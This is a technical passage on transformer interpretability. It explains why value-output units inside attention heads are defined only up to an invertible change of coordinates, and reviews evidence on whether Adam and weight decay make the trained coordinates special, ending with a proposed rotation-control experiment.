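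Experiments on edited models come close to step 3 for whole attention layers. Cao and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, favour transport, because attention layers began to support the new answer even though their weights had not changed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found a different pattern in edited models that fall back on their original answer. In later layers, the output of some attention modules gave the original answer a much higher probability than their input did, while the feed-forward layers lowered it. These modules may store the old fact, or they may carry it from a token whose vector the edit did not change. Splitting their output by attended token, as in step 1, would show which tokens to check.

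## Changing the coordinates inside a head without changing its output

The experiments described so far use the rows of a head's value matrix and the columns of its output matrix as training left them. But many other sets of rows and columns would give the head exactly the same output. This is the main objection to treating value-output units as neurons, because a researcher who finds a "Paris" unit in one version of a head may find no such unit in an equivalent version.

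### The proof

Take a head whose value vectors have 128 entries, as in Llama-7B, and choose any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $S$. Invertible means that another matrix, $S^{-1}$, undoes its effect. Now change the head's two matrices as follows:

$$W_V \to S\,W_V , \qquad W_O \to W_O\,S^{-1} .$$

The head's output becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O S^{-1})(S\,W_V)\,\mathbf{x}_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_j = \mathbf{h}_i ,$$

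because $S^{-1}S$ cancels. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ stay the same, since they come from the query and key matrices, which the change leaves alone. The head therefore writes the same vector for every text, and all later layers receive the same input as before. (If the value matrix has a bias, it has to be multiplied by $S$ too.)

The units, however, are different. The new coefficients are $S$ times the old ones, and the new reading and writing vectors are

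$$\mathbf{r}'_k = \sum_l S_{kl}\,\mathbf{r}_l , \qquad \mathbf{w}'_k = \sum_l (S^{-1})_{lk}\,\mathbf{w}_l ,$$

so each new unit is generally a mixture of all 128 old ones.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, also proves that these are the only changes that keep the OV matrix the same. Suppose two versions of a head have the same OV matrix and use all 128 dimensions. The columns of each output matrix then form a basis for the space of vectors the head can write. Exactly one invertible matrix converts one basis into the other, and the value matrices must differ by its inverse. The head's computation therefore determines the OV matrix but not how that matrix splits into units.

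Van Nierop (2024) derived this freedom for each head separately in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) list it as an exact symmetry of the value and output matrices that keeps $W_O W_V$ fixed.

A matrix $S$ for one Llama-7B head has 16,384 entries, so across its 1,024 heads about 16.8 million numbers can be chosen freely without changing the model's output. Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters of all kinds in the smallest GPT-2, or 1.3% of the total. The value and output matrices account for 589,824 of them.

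### The Paris and Rome head in new coordinates

The two-unit head from the second section had value rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its output columns stood for "Paris" and "Rome". It attended to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and its output was (1, 0.5). Now rewrite it with

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, without changing any lengths. It is its own inverse. Below, "rotation" means any change that preserves lengths, with or without a flip.

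The table compares the two versions. Its last two rows use the log-probability-increase score for "Paris", assuming that the vocabulary has only these two words and that the stream starts at (0, 0).

| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 reads | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Unit 2 reads | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Unit 1 writes | (1, 0), "Paris" | (0.71, 0.71), "Paris plus Rome" |
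| Unit 2 writes | (0, 1), "Rome" | (0.71, −0.71), "Paris minus Rome" |
| Coefficients | 1 and 0.5 | 1.06 and 0.35 |
| Head's output | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Output without unit 2 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Output without unit 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| Score of unit 1 for "Paris" | +0.38 | 0 |
| Score of unit 2 for "Paris" | −0.28 | +0.22 |

In the original coordinates, deleting unit 2 removes "Rome" and leaves "Paris" untouched, so unit 1 looks like the place where the head keeps "Paris". In the rotated coordinates, deleting unit 2 leaves the two words tied, so "Paris" is now attributed entirely to unit 2. Both descriptions are correct, and no experiment on the head's inputs and outputs could favour either one.

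Rotation also changes what the units read. In the original version, only the "Rome" unit's coefficient depends on which token the head attends to. In the rotated version, both coefficients do, because each unit reads only one of the two tokens. Someone studying what the units read might therefore prefer the rotated version, though the original would be preferable for studying word lists.

$S$ doesn't have to be a rotation. With

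$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

unit 1 still writes "Paris", but its coefficient is 6. Unit 2 keeps its coefficient of 0.5 and now writes (−10, 1). The two units add (6, 0) and (−5, 0.5), which still sum to (1, 0.5). Deleting unit 2 now leaves (6, 0), a far stronger push towards "Paris" than the whole head ever gave.

Kim proves that such effects have no upper limit. Deleting a unit removes its contribution $\mathbf{w}_k\mathbf{r}_k^{\top}$ from the OV matrix. If the head has at least two units, a suitable $S$ can give this contribution any size from the OV matrix's smallest non-zero singular value upwards. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Deleting unit 70, for instance, can therefore change the head by a small or an arbitrarily large amount, depending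 on the choice of coordinates.

The large positive and negative scores in Llama-7B nearly cancelled, but the amount of cancellation depends on the coordinates, as the example with the 10 shows. It therefore describes the units in the trained version of the weights, not what the heads compute.

Word lists have the same weakness. A Llama-7B head can write any vector in a space of up to 128 dimensions, and a suitable $S$ can make any non-zero vector in that space the writing vector of a single unit. The head whose unit 70 projects to "German", "Greek" and "Netherlands" can write in that direction in every version. The remaining question is why one unit of the trained version lines up with that direction.

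### Why feed-forward neurons don't have this freedom

The same trick doesn't work in general for a feed-forward layer, because the layer applies an activation function $f$ between its two matrices. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the list of dot products that the first matrix produces, the layer's output is $W_2 f(\mathbf{m})$, where $W_2$ is the second matrix. After the change it would be $W_2 S^{-1} f(S\mathbf{m})$, and $S^{-1}$ and $S$ can't cancel because $f$ is between them.

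Suppose two ReLU neurons write "Paris" and "Rome" as before, and their dot products on some input are 1 and −1. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the layer writes (1, 0). With the 45-degree matrix, the dot products become 0 and 1.41. ReLU changes neither, and the rotated writing vectors turn them into (1, −1), so the layer now suppresses "Rome".

With ReLU, two kinds of change to the neurons leave the output the same. One is reordering them, because $f$ treats every neuron alike. The other is rescaling them, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(am) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ for any positive $a$, so a neuron's reading vector can be doubled if its writing vector is halved. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (Mohan, 2026) proves this for a wider family of functions that raise the output of ReLU to a power $\alpha$. A factor of $a$ before the activation then becomes $a^{\alpha}$ after it, which the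 next matrix can cancel.

Other changes fail because a ReLU neuron leaves a mark on the layer's output. The output is a straight-line function of the input except where some neuron switches on or off. At that boundary its slope jumps by $\mathbf{w}_i\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}$, the product of that neuron's two vectors. In principle, someone who could only feed vectors into the layer and observe the results could find each boundary and recover the neuron's vectors, up to rescaling and a choice of sign. (Neurons that switch at the same boundary are an exception.)

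An attention head with fixed attention weights has no such boundaries. Its output has one slope, the OV matrix. This matrix is the sum of 128 products of this kind, and we can recover only the sum from the head's inputs and outputs.

The activation function determines how much freedom is left.

| Between the two matrices | Reordering | Rescaling | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Yes | Yes, by positive factors | No |
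| GELU (GPT-2) | Yes | No | No |
| Gated SiLU (Llama) | Yes | Yes, between the ungated reading vector and the writing vector | No |
| No activation function (value and output matrices) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with any invertible matrix |

Van Nierop's derivation allows no change in a feed-forward layer, which is slightly too strict because it leaves out reordering the neurons and the rescaling that some activations permit. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) combines both with the value-output freedom to make model files smaller. It searches for an equivalent version of the weights that an ordinary compression program can pack more tightly. For SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, the search saved 14,416 bytes of a file of about 208 million, and the outputs on sampled inputs were identical. The saving is negligible, but the experiment confirms that a real model's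 stored numbers can change without changing its behaviour.

These differences are the reason for the term privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as an activation function that zeroes many entries, encourages a model's features to line up with its coordinates. By their account, the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis are the tokens, the attention weights and the outputs of the feed-forward activation function, so value vectors don't have one.

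A privileged basis only encourages features to align with individual coordinates, so it doesn't guarantee that single neurons have clear meanings. The lack of one also doesn't prove that a head's trained coordinates are random, since training could favour some coordinates even where the architecture doesn't.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a quantity changes when the weights are rewritten without changing the model's function, it is a property of how the weights are written and not of the function. They apply this rule to angles between query or key vectors, which such rewriting can change. It can also change angles between value vectors. In the Paris and Rome head, the two tokens have perpendicular value vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix with the 10 turns them into (11, 1) and (−9, −1), which point in almost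 opposite directions. Each token's output to the residual stream is the same in both versions, so angles between those outputs don't depend on how the weights are written.

### What limits the freedom in attention

Each head has its own $S$, which can't mix units from different heads. Two heads generally have different attention weights, so a unit that combined coordinates from both would need two sets of weights at once. The division of a layer into heads is therefore less arbitrary than the division of a head into units, because only the division into heads affects how the layer behaves.

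Grouped-query attention reduces this freedom further. The heads in a group share a value matrix, so they must also share one $S$, and each head's output matrix must be multiplied by the same $S^{-1}$. In a layer with 32 heads of 128 units in eight groups, this cuts the number of free entries from 524,288 to 131,072. Each group can still use any invertible matrix, though, so its units are as arbitrary as those of an ordinary head. The four units that share a reading vector do so for every choice of $S$, but the vector itself depends on $S$.

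Queries and keys have a similar freedom, because only their dot products matter. Multiplying the key matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ has no effect on the attention weights if the query matrix is multiplied by the transpose of $M^{-1}$. (François and Ravera allow only rotations here, because they multiply both matrices by the same one.)

Rotary position encoding, which Llama and many other models use, removes most of this freedom. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. A matrix that mixed pairs with different speeds would change the attention weights. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that only one rotation and one rescaling per pair remain free. For a head with 128-entry queries, that is 128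 free numbers instead of 16,384. Van Nierop's figure of 201 million redundant parameters for the largest LLaMA model is too high because it does not account for this restriction.

Kim points out that rotary encoding doesn't change the values, because a head rescales and mixes them only after it has computed the attention weights. The same coordinate changes between the value and output matrices therefore leave the head's output unchanged with or without rotary encoding. In a rotary model, the architecture distinguishes pairs of query and key coordinates, though not single ones, but it still doesn't distinguish any particular value coordinates. This is awkward for the neuron reading, which relies on the value coordinates because only they have writing vectors.

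Some newer designs put a gate on the value coordinates, which removes most of the freedom there too, and a later section covers them.

### Which scores survive

Some scores from earlier sections stay the same under a wider range of coordinate changes than others. Rescaling, one such change, multiplies a unit's reading vector by a positive number and divides its writing vector by the same number.

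| Quantity | After rescaling single units | After rotating the units |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's coefficient | Changes | Changes |
| Length of a unit's writing vector | Changes | Changes |
| Order of the words in a unit's word list | Same | Changes |
| Coefficient times writing vector | Same | Changes |
| Log-probability-increase score of a unit | Same | Changes |
| Effect of deleting a unit | Same | Changes |
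| Sum of the squared coefficients of a head | Changes | Same |
| Token table and output of a head | Same | Same |
| Effect of deleting a head | Same | Same |

Scores that use only the coefficient are the least reliable. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* ranks units this way. Multiplying an active unit's row of the value matrix by 1,000 and dividing its column of the output matrix by 1,000 would almost always put that unit at the top of the ranking, without changing the model's predictions.

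Yu and Ananiadou's score depends on $c_k\mathbf{w}_k$, the coefficient times the writing vector. Rescaling multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number, so the product doesn't change. Rotation does change it, as the Paris and Rome example showed. Kim proves that reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve every unit's contribution. If a new unit contributes the same matrix to the OV matrix as some old unit, then $\mathbf{w}'_k$ must be a multiple of the old unit's writing vector. Because the columns of the output matrix are independent, column $k$ of $S^{-1}$ can then have only one non-zero entry. If this holds for every unit, $S$ only reorders and rescales.

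Gradient-based attribution, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, is also partly unaffected by a change of coordinates when applied to value-output units. It multiplies each coefficient by the answer's sensitivity to that coefficient, so rescaling a unit doesn't change its score. A rotation redistributes the scores among a head's units but leaves their total unchanged, so the head's score is reliable even though the scores of its units aren't.

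Yu and Ananiadou's finding that certain heads specialise in geographical answers does not depend on the choice of coordinates inside a head, and neither do Elhelo and Geva's token tables. The ablation of 200 top-scoring attention units does, because a rotated version of the same model would have a different set of units to remove.

Editing methods can be checked in the same way. Liu and colleagues' formula for changing the output matrix passes the test, even though it is written in terms of unit coefficients. Changing coordinates multiplies the coefficients by $S$, and the formula then gives $\Delta S^{-1}$ instead of $\Delta$. This is the same edit in the new coordinates, so the edited model behaves identically whichever coordinates are used.

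Quantities that don't depend on coordinates can still be informative. Bento's paper tests one that uses only the query and key matrices:

$$\rho = \operatorname*{average}_{\Delta}\; \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top}\,(R(\Delta) - I)\,W_K \rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert^2} .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between two tokens, $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation that rotary encoding applies for that distance, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\rho$ measures how strongly position can influence where a head attends. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a low $\rho$ tended to be the induction heads described earlier. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and a measure of induction behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and in every model the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$. But a low $\rho$ doesn't make a head an induction head,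 and the result concerns where heads attend, not what they write.

### Kim's experiments with rescaled heads

Kim's paper shows how much a careless choice of coordinates can matter in practice. It is about the parameter gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error changes as each weight changes. Engineers who want a smaller model often rank its heads by gradient size and prune (remove) the lowest-ranked ones.

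Suppose a head's query matrix is multiplied by a positive number $c$ and its key matrix is divided by $c$. The attention weights don't change, but the gradient of the query matrix shrinks by a factor of $c$ and that of the key matrix grows by the same factor. If their squared sizes were $a$ and $b$, the head's score becomes

$$g(c) = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c^2} + b\,c^2} .$$

A head with $a = b = 1$ scores 1.41 and one with $a = b = 4$ scores 2.83, so the second looks more important. Setting $c = 3$ for the first head raises its score to 3.02 and reverses the order.

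The general theorem follows from the shape of $g$. As $c$ varies, a head's score has a minimum but no maximum, provided neither gradient is zero. Each head can be rescaled independently, so rescaling can raise all the scores above the highest of these minimums and put the heads in any order without changing the model's predictions. Kim demonstrated this on DistilBERT, a small model for classifying text, by exactly reversing the ranking of a layer's 12 heads with factors between 0.159 and 4.53.

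In the main experiment, Kim ran 66 audits on seven text-classification models built on BERT and three similar designs. Each audit rescaled the heads of one layer, through either the query and key matrices or the value and output matrices, and confirmed that the predictions did not change. In the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling was still in the top three afterward. Ranking heads by how much the model's output changed when each was removed gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 audits.

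A further 14 audits rescaled the heads in every layer and pruned the lowest-ranked 15%. The largest gap between pruning by the original weights and pruning by the rescaled weights came from a version of ELECTRA that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 95.18% before pruning. Removing 22 heads chosen from the original weights cut this to 50.92%, about chance, while removing 22 chosen from the rescaled weights left it at 94.84%. The two lists differed in only four heads. The trained scaling is therefore not necessarily the right one for choosing which heads to prune.

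These audits are stress tests, with factors from 0.125 to 10. In the eight public models that Kim measured, the paired matrices already had similar sizes, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them exactly. Smaller changes still had an effect in a separate set of DistilBERT audits, where Kim limited the factors to between 0.5 and 2 and the average overlap of the top three heads was 0.787. In a model that detects paraphrases, mild rescaling of the value and output matrices changed which heads were pruned, and the accuracies of the two pruned versions differed by 17.89 percentage points.

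Balancing the paired matrices before measuring the gradients removed the disagreement in every audit, but it doesn't ensure that the selected heads are good ones to prune, since two versions of a model can lead to the same harmful choice.

The attention audits, however, only multiply a whole head by one number, which corresponds to $S = cI$, and never rotate the value coordinates. The scaling multiplies every unit's coefficient by $c$ and divides its writing vector by $c$, so $c_k\mathbf{w}_k$ stays the same. Yu and Ananiadou's unit scores would therefore not have changed in any of the 66 audits. The figures of 1/3, 50.92% and 94.84% are evidence against ranking heads by raw gradients, not against those scores, and they show how much can depend on an arbitrary choice.

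Kim did mix coordinates in another part of the models. The final matrix of a text classifier can be written as a product of two smaller matrices, whose shared coordinates can be changed without changing the product, as with a value and output matrix. Mixing these coordinates left the predictions unchanged but changed the effect of deleting single coordinates. The average effect of a deletion ranged from 0.906 to 1.532 times its original size. Balancing didn't prevent this, because it corrects the scale of the coordinates but not their direction.

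Kim also constructs a score that is the same for every invertible matrix $S$. It measures the importance of the product of two matrices as a whole, so it could apply to a head's OV matrix. It does not score single coordinates, because those depend on the choice of $S$.

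## Testing whether training makes the trained coordinates special

The proof shows that a head's value coordinates can change without affecting its output, but it doesn't cover how the weights got their values. Training adjusts the individual entries of the value and output matrices. If it treats some coordinates differently from others, the trained head could have readable units even though countless other versions compute the same function. Someone can therefore accept the proof and still defend the neuron reading.

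Whether training makes a head's value coordinates special depends partly on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If a researcher rotates the value coordinates before training, the gradients rotate in the same way, so the rotated and unrotated runs differ only by that rotation and compute the same function at every step. If the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, which looks the same after any rotation, gradient descent is exactly as likely to end at any rotated version of a head as at the one it produced. A readable unit would then be an accident of the random start. Real training usually uses a different optimizer and adds weight decay.

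### Adam's separate step for every weight

Most language models learn with Adam or a close variant. For every weight $\theta$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and makes the update

$$\theta \;\to\; \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

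*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Written as an attention head, it has two units whose reading and writing vectors are single numbers. Both numbers are 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, so the OV matrix is the single number 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes all four numbers to about 0.71 and leaves the OV matrix at 1. The model's error is half the square of the OV matrix, and the step size is 0.1.

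| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of units 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Their gradients | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Weights after one step of gradient descent | 0.9 and 0 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| OV matrix after gradient descent | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights after one step of Adam | 0.9 and 0 | 0.61 and 0.61 |
| OV matrix after Adam | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On its first step, Adam subtracts about 0.1 from every weight with a positive gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. The rotated head has twice as many such weights, so its OV matrix shrinks more. After one step, the two heads no longer compute the same function.

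Adam's training path doesn't depend on the order or signs of the coordinates, but a general rotation changes it. Singh proves that a general rotation also changes the path of any optimizer that applies a fixed non-linear function to each gradient entry separately. Adam could therefore make single coordinates special, but the argument doesn't imply that they would come to represent anything.

### Outliers in the residual stream

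The first evidence that training makes coordinates special in language models came from the residual stream. Its coordinates should also be arbitrary, because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through full matrices. But in large models, some stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than the others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters.

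Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values push it much higher. If a model's features point in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3. It was almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, so something had favoured the trained coordinates.

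They then tested two explanations other than Adam:

- **Layer normalisation** rescales the stream in a way that depends slightly on the coordinates. Replacing it with a version that gives the same result in any rotated coordinates left the outliers in place.
- **Rounding** could favour some coordinates, because computers store numbers with limited precision. However, rotating every matrix of the trained model barely changed its prediction error. Models that rotated the stream on every read and write during training also learned as well as the original.

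This left Adam as the most likely cause. Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in 2024 by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimizers. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients without rescaling them weight by weight. Adam reached the same error in about one-sixteenth as many steps.

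Adam isn't the only influence on the size of the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) removed the normalisation layers from a model with 1.2 billion parameters, compensated for their loss in other ways, and reduced the kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude while still training with an Adam variant. It also got smaller outliers by applying the same kind of weight-by-weight update in rotated coordinates, which the optimizer recomputes during training. The two sets of results on normalisation are compatible, because a normalisation layer that works the same in all rotated coordinates can't make one set of coordinates special, but it can still help outliers grow once Adam has done so.

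The 2023 experiments suggest that the effect may be weaker inside heads. When all layers shared a single rotation, strong outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers computed in, but when every read and write had its own rotation, only small ones appeared. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the outliers come mainly from all the layers working in the same coordinates. Only two matrices use a head's value coordinates, or a few more if several heads share a value matrix, so this cause is absent there.

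### Weight decay rules out everything except rotations

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the model's error:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert W_O\rVert^2 + \lVert W_V\rVert^2\right).$$

The error depends only on the OV matrix, but the weight decay penalty depends on how the value and output matrices factor it. In the Paris and Rome head from the previous section, the squared entries of these two matrices add up to 6 in the original coordinates, 6 after the 45-degree rotation, and 306 after the change of coordinates that used the number 10. Weight decay therefore pushes training away from the last version but penalizes the other two equally.

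Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove a general result. Let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the OV matrix. At a stationary point, where the error and the penalty pull equally hard in opposite directions,

$$G\,W_V^{\top} = -\lambda W_O , \qquad W_O^{\top} G = -\lambda W_V .$$

Multiplying the first equation on the left by $W_O^{\top}$ and the second on the right by $W_V^{\top}$ makes their left sides identical, so their right sides must be equal too:

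$$W_O^{\top} W_O = W_V W_V^{\top} .$$

The dot product of any two writing vectors therefore equals that of the matching reading vectors, so each unit's reading and writing vectors have the same length. Two versions of a head that both satisfy this condition and have the same OV matrix can differ only by a rotation. For a Llama-7B head, this leaves 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 free parameters out of 16,384.

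Large models don't train all the way to a stationary point, but Kobayashi and colleagues show that the imbalance between the two matrices shrinks exponentially fast in an idealised form of gradient descent with very small steps. Adam's rescaling can disturb the balance, but Kim measured public models and found paired matrices of similar size, as described in the previous section. Weight decay therefore supports one part of the neuron reading, because a trained head is unlikely to be in a version with huge contributions that cancel. Weight decay doesn't favour one rotation over another, so only Adam or some other part of training could make single units special.

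### Do single stream coordinates carry meaning?

A coordinate can be an outlier without meaning anything, for example by being large for every word. A more direct test of meaning is whether single stream coordinates match something outside the model better than rotated coordinates do. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 12 models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

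The first target was another language model. Both models processed the same 627 sentences, and the researchers recorded each stream coordinate's average value on each sentence. Using some of the sentences, they matched every coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation of these pairs on the remaining sentences. They repeated the procedure with ten random rotations of the stream vectors and averaged the results. Rotations preserve the distances between the sentences' vectors, so any fall in correlation must come from the choice of coordinates.

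The average correlation was 0.27 in the trained coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the correlation was higher in the trained coordinates for all 12 pairs of models. Two models with the same design and different random starts had a higher correlation, 0.30, but it dropped about as much under rotation as it did for other pairs.

The second target was brain activity from people who read the same sentences in a scanner. A random rotation cut the correlation by 17% in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and by 27% in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052), and it fell for every model in both. The correlations were low throughout, partly because the scanner data are noisy and partly because a single coordinate explains very little of the activity in a small piece of brain tissue.

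de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, fitting it on some sentences and testing it on others. The brain comparison that used all the language-responsive tissue gave these average correlations:

| | Random rotation | Trained coordinates | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

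In both experiments, the trained coordinates scored about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. They fell further short of the best rotation when the target was another model or a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers therefore call the coordinates "partially canonical".

Most of the advantage came from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models with different random starts at 29 points during training, for five model sizes. At the start of training, the trained coordinates had an average advantage of 0.003, which could be chance. By the end it was 0.014, and the largest increase came after 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. They suggest that Adam may cause the advantage by giving separate step sizes to the weights that feed-forward neurons use to write to each stream coordinate. A coordinate that gets most of its input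 from a few neurons could then come to share their specialities.

The advantage of 0.021 is for the residual stream's coordinates. Rotating them leaves a head's value coordinates unchanged, so the advantage is not evidence for attention neurons. It does show that training can make formally arbitrary coordinates somewhat meaningful, and it gives a rough idea of how small such an effect can be.

### What experiments inside heads have shown

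Singh's experiments come closest to testing coordinates inside heads. They compared "twins", two copies of a small transformer that initially compute the same function and then train on the same data in the same order. The model had two layers with four heads each and learned to add numbers modulo 47. In one pair, the copies differed only by a random rotation of each head's query and key matrices. In another, they differed by tiny random changes to the weights, which showed how far two copies could diverge from rounding errors alone.

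After the first step with Adam, the rotated twins differed by four orders of magnitude more than the rounding twins. By the end of training, the products of the rotated twins' query and key matrices differed by 56%. With gradient descent, or a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights, the rotated twins stayed as close to each other as the rounding twins did.

These results show that Adam responds to the coordinates inside a head, at least for queries and keys. The same reasoning applies to value and output matrices, since the model depends on them only through their product. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists both the query-key and value-output pairs among the matrices whose rotations change Adam's path, and builds optimizers that follow the rotations correctly. Singh also found the effect in LoRA, which adapts a trained model by adding the product of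 two narrow matrices to its weights. That product has the same form as an OV matrix.

The twins don't show that either set of coordinates is readable, though, because two rotated copies can follow different paths and both end with units that mix everything together. The trained coordinates would support the neuron reading only if they scored better than rotated ones on some measure of meaning.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, looked in trained heads for coordinates whose size over a whole text was more than five times the average for their head. They found them in the queries and keys of models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, often at similar positions in different heads. They found no such pattern in the values, and none anywhere in GPT-2 or OPT, which don't use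 rotary encoding.

The large entries matter when the model has to use information in its prompt. When Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entries with an average while Gemma2-9B read its prompt, the model's score on maths word problems fell from 81.3% to 15.1%, and it could no longer find a passkey hidden in the text. Its accuracy on facts about cities fell less, from 99.7% to 76.4%. Replacing the smallest entries had almost no effect.

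Jin and colleagues found no outliers in the values, which fits the architecture because rotary encoding acts on queries and keys but not on values. This also suggests that Adam alone doesn't produce very large outliers there. But they measured size and didn't compare the trained coordinates with rotated ones, and a value coordinate could have a clear meaning without being large.

No published experiment seems to have compared a head's trained value coordinates with rotated ones, so whether training makes value-output units special is an open question. That comparison would answer it and take fairly little compute.

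### A rotation control for value-output units

The control produces many rotated versions of the model, which have different units but the same behaviour. If training makes the trained model's units special, they should outperform units from the rotated versions. This is a stricter test than Yu and Ananiadou's comparison with random units, because the rotated units go through the same scoring and selection as the trained ones.

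1. **Equalise the lengths.** Rescale each unit so that its reading and writing vectors are equally long. This matters because what counts as a random direction depends on the scale of the coordinates. Yao and colleagues raise this problem for a study that compared directions in different heads with directions drawn evenly from a sphere. Stretching the head's coordinates distorts the sphere and changes the baseline.
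2. **Rotate.** Draw a random rotation $Q$ for each head, and replace $W_V$ with $QW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OQ^{\top}$. Heads that share a value matrix must also share $Q$.
3. **Check the outputs.** Run the original and the rotated model on the same texts. Their predictions should differ only by rounding errors. Singh's twins suggest two useful checks, one with $Q$ set to the identity matrix, to catch mistakes in the code, and one with tiny random changes to the weights, to show how large rounding effects are.
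4. **Score the new units.** Compute the log-probability-increase score for every unit in the rotated model and select the top units afresh. This doesn't need another run, because the new coefficients are the recorded ones multiplied by $Q$.
5. **Compare the word lists.** Mix the lists from trained and rotated units, and ask annotators who don't know which is which to mark the words that share a concept.
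6. **Compare ablations.** Remove the top 1, 5, 20 and 200 attention units without touching any feed-forward neurons, and record how far the probability of the right answer falls. Do the same for unrelated answers.
7. **Repeat** with many rotations.

Comparing against more random rotations allows a stronger conclusion. If the trained coordinates were no more special than a random rotation, the trained version would rank first by chance 9% of the time (1 in 11) when compared with 10 rotated versions, and 1% of the time when compared with 99.

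Ablation can look more damaging in a bad set of coordinates. In the original Paris and Rome head, the two units push the score of "Paris" by 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by about 13 degrees in one direction changes this to 1.06 and −0.06. Deleting the top unit now removes more than the head's total push of 1, even though the rotation only mixed "Rome" into a clean "Paris" unit. With thousands of units, such cancellations accumulate, so removing 200 units could well do more damage in rotated coordinates than in trained ones. The results for removing one or five units are more informative, since a head that keeps "Paris" in one unit should lose most of its push when that unit is removed.

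A measure of concentration avoids ablation altogether. Let $p_k$ be unit $k$'s push on the answer's score, which is its coefficient times the dot product $u_k = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_k$. The total push, $p = \sum_k p_k$, is the same in all coordinates, but the sum of the squares is larger when a few units do most of the work. For a head with $n$ units, the average of this sum over all rotations is

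$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}\rVert^2\,\lVert \mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + 2p^2}{n+2},$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are the lists of coefficients and dot products. For the Paris and Rome head this gives (1.25 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 0.81. The original coordinates score 1, above the average, and the 45-degree rotation scores 0.63, below it. One head on one prompt proves nothing, because some rotation always comes out above average. If the trained coordinates of a large model scored above the formula across most heads and prompts, that would be good evidence that training concentrates a head's effect in few units.

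The word lists and the ablations can disagree, and each combination has a different interpretation.

| Trained units' words, compared with rotated units | Damage from removing a few trained units, compared with rotated units | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More coherent | Greater | Training has made the value coordinates special, and the neuron reading has support in this model |
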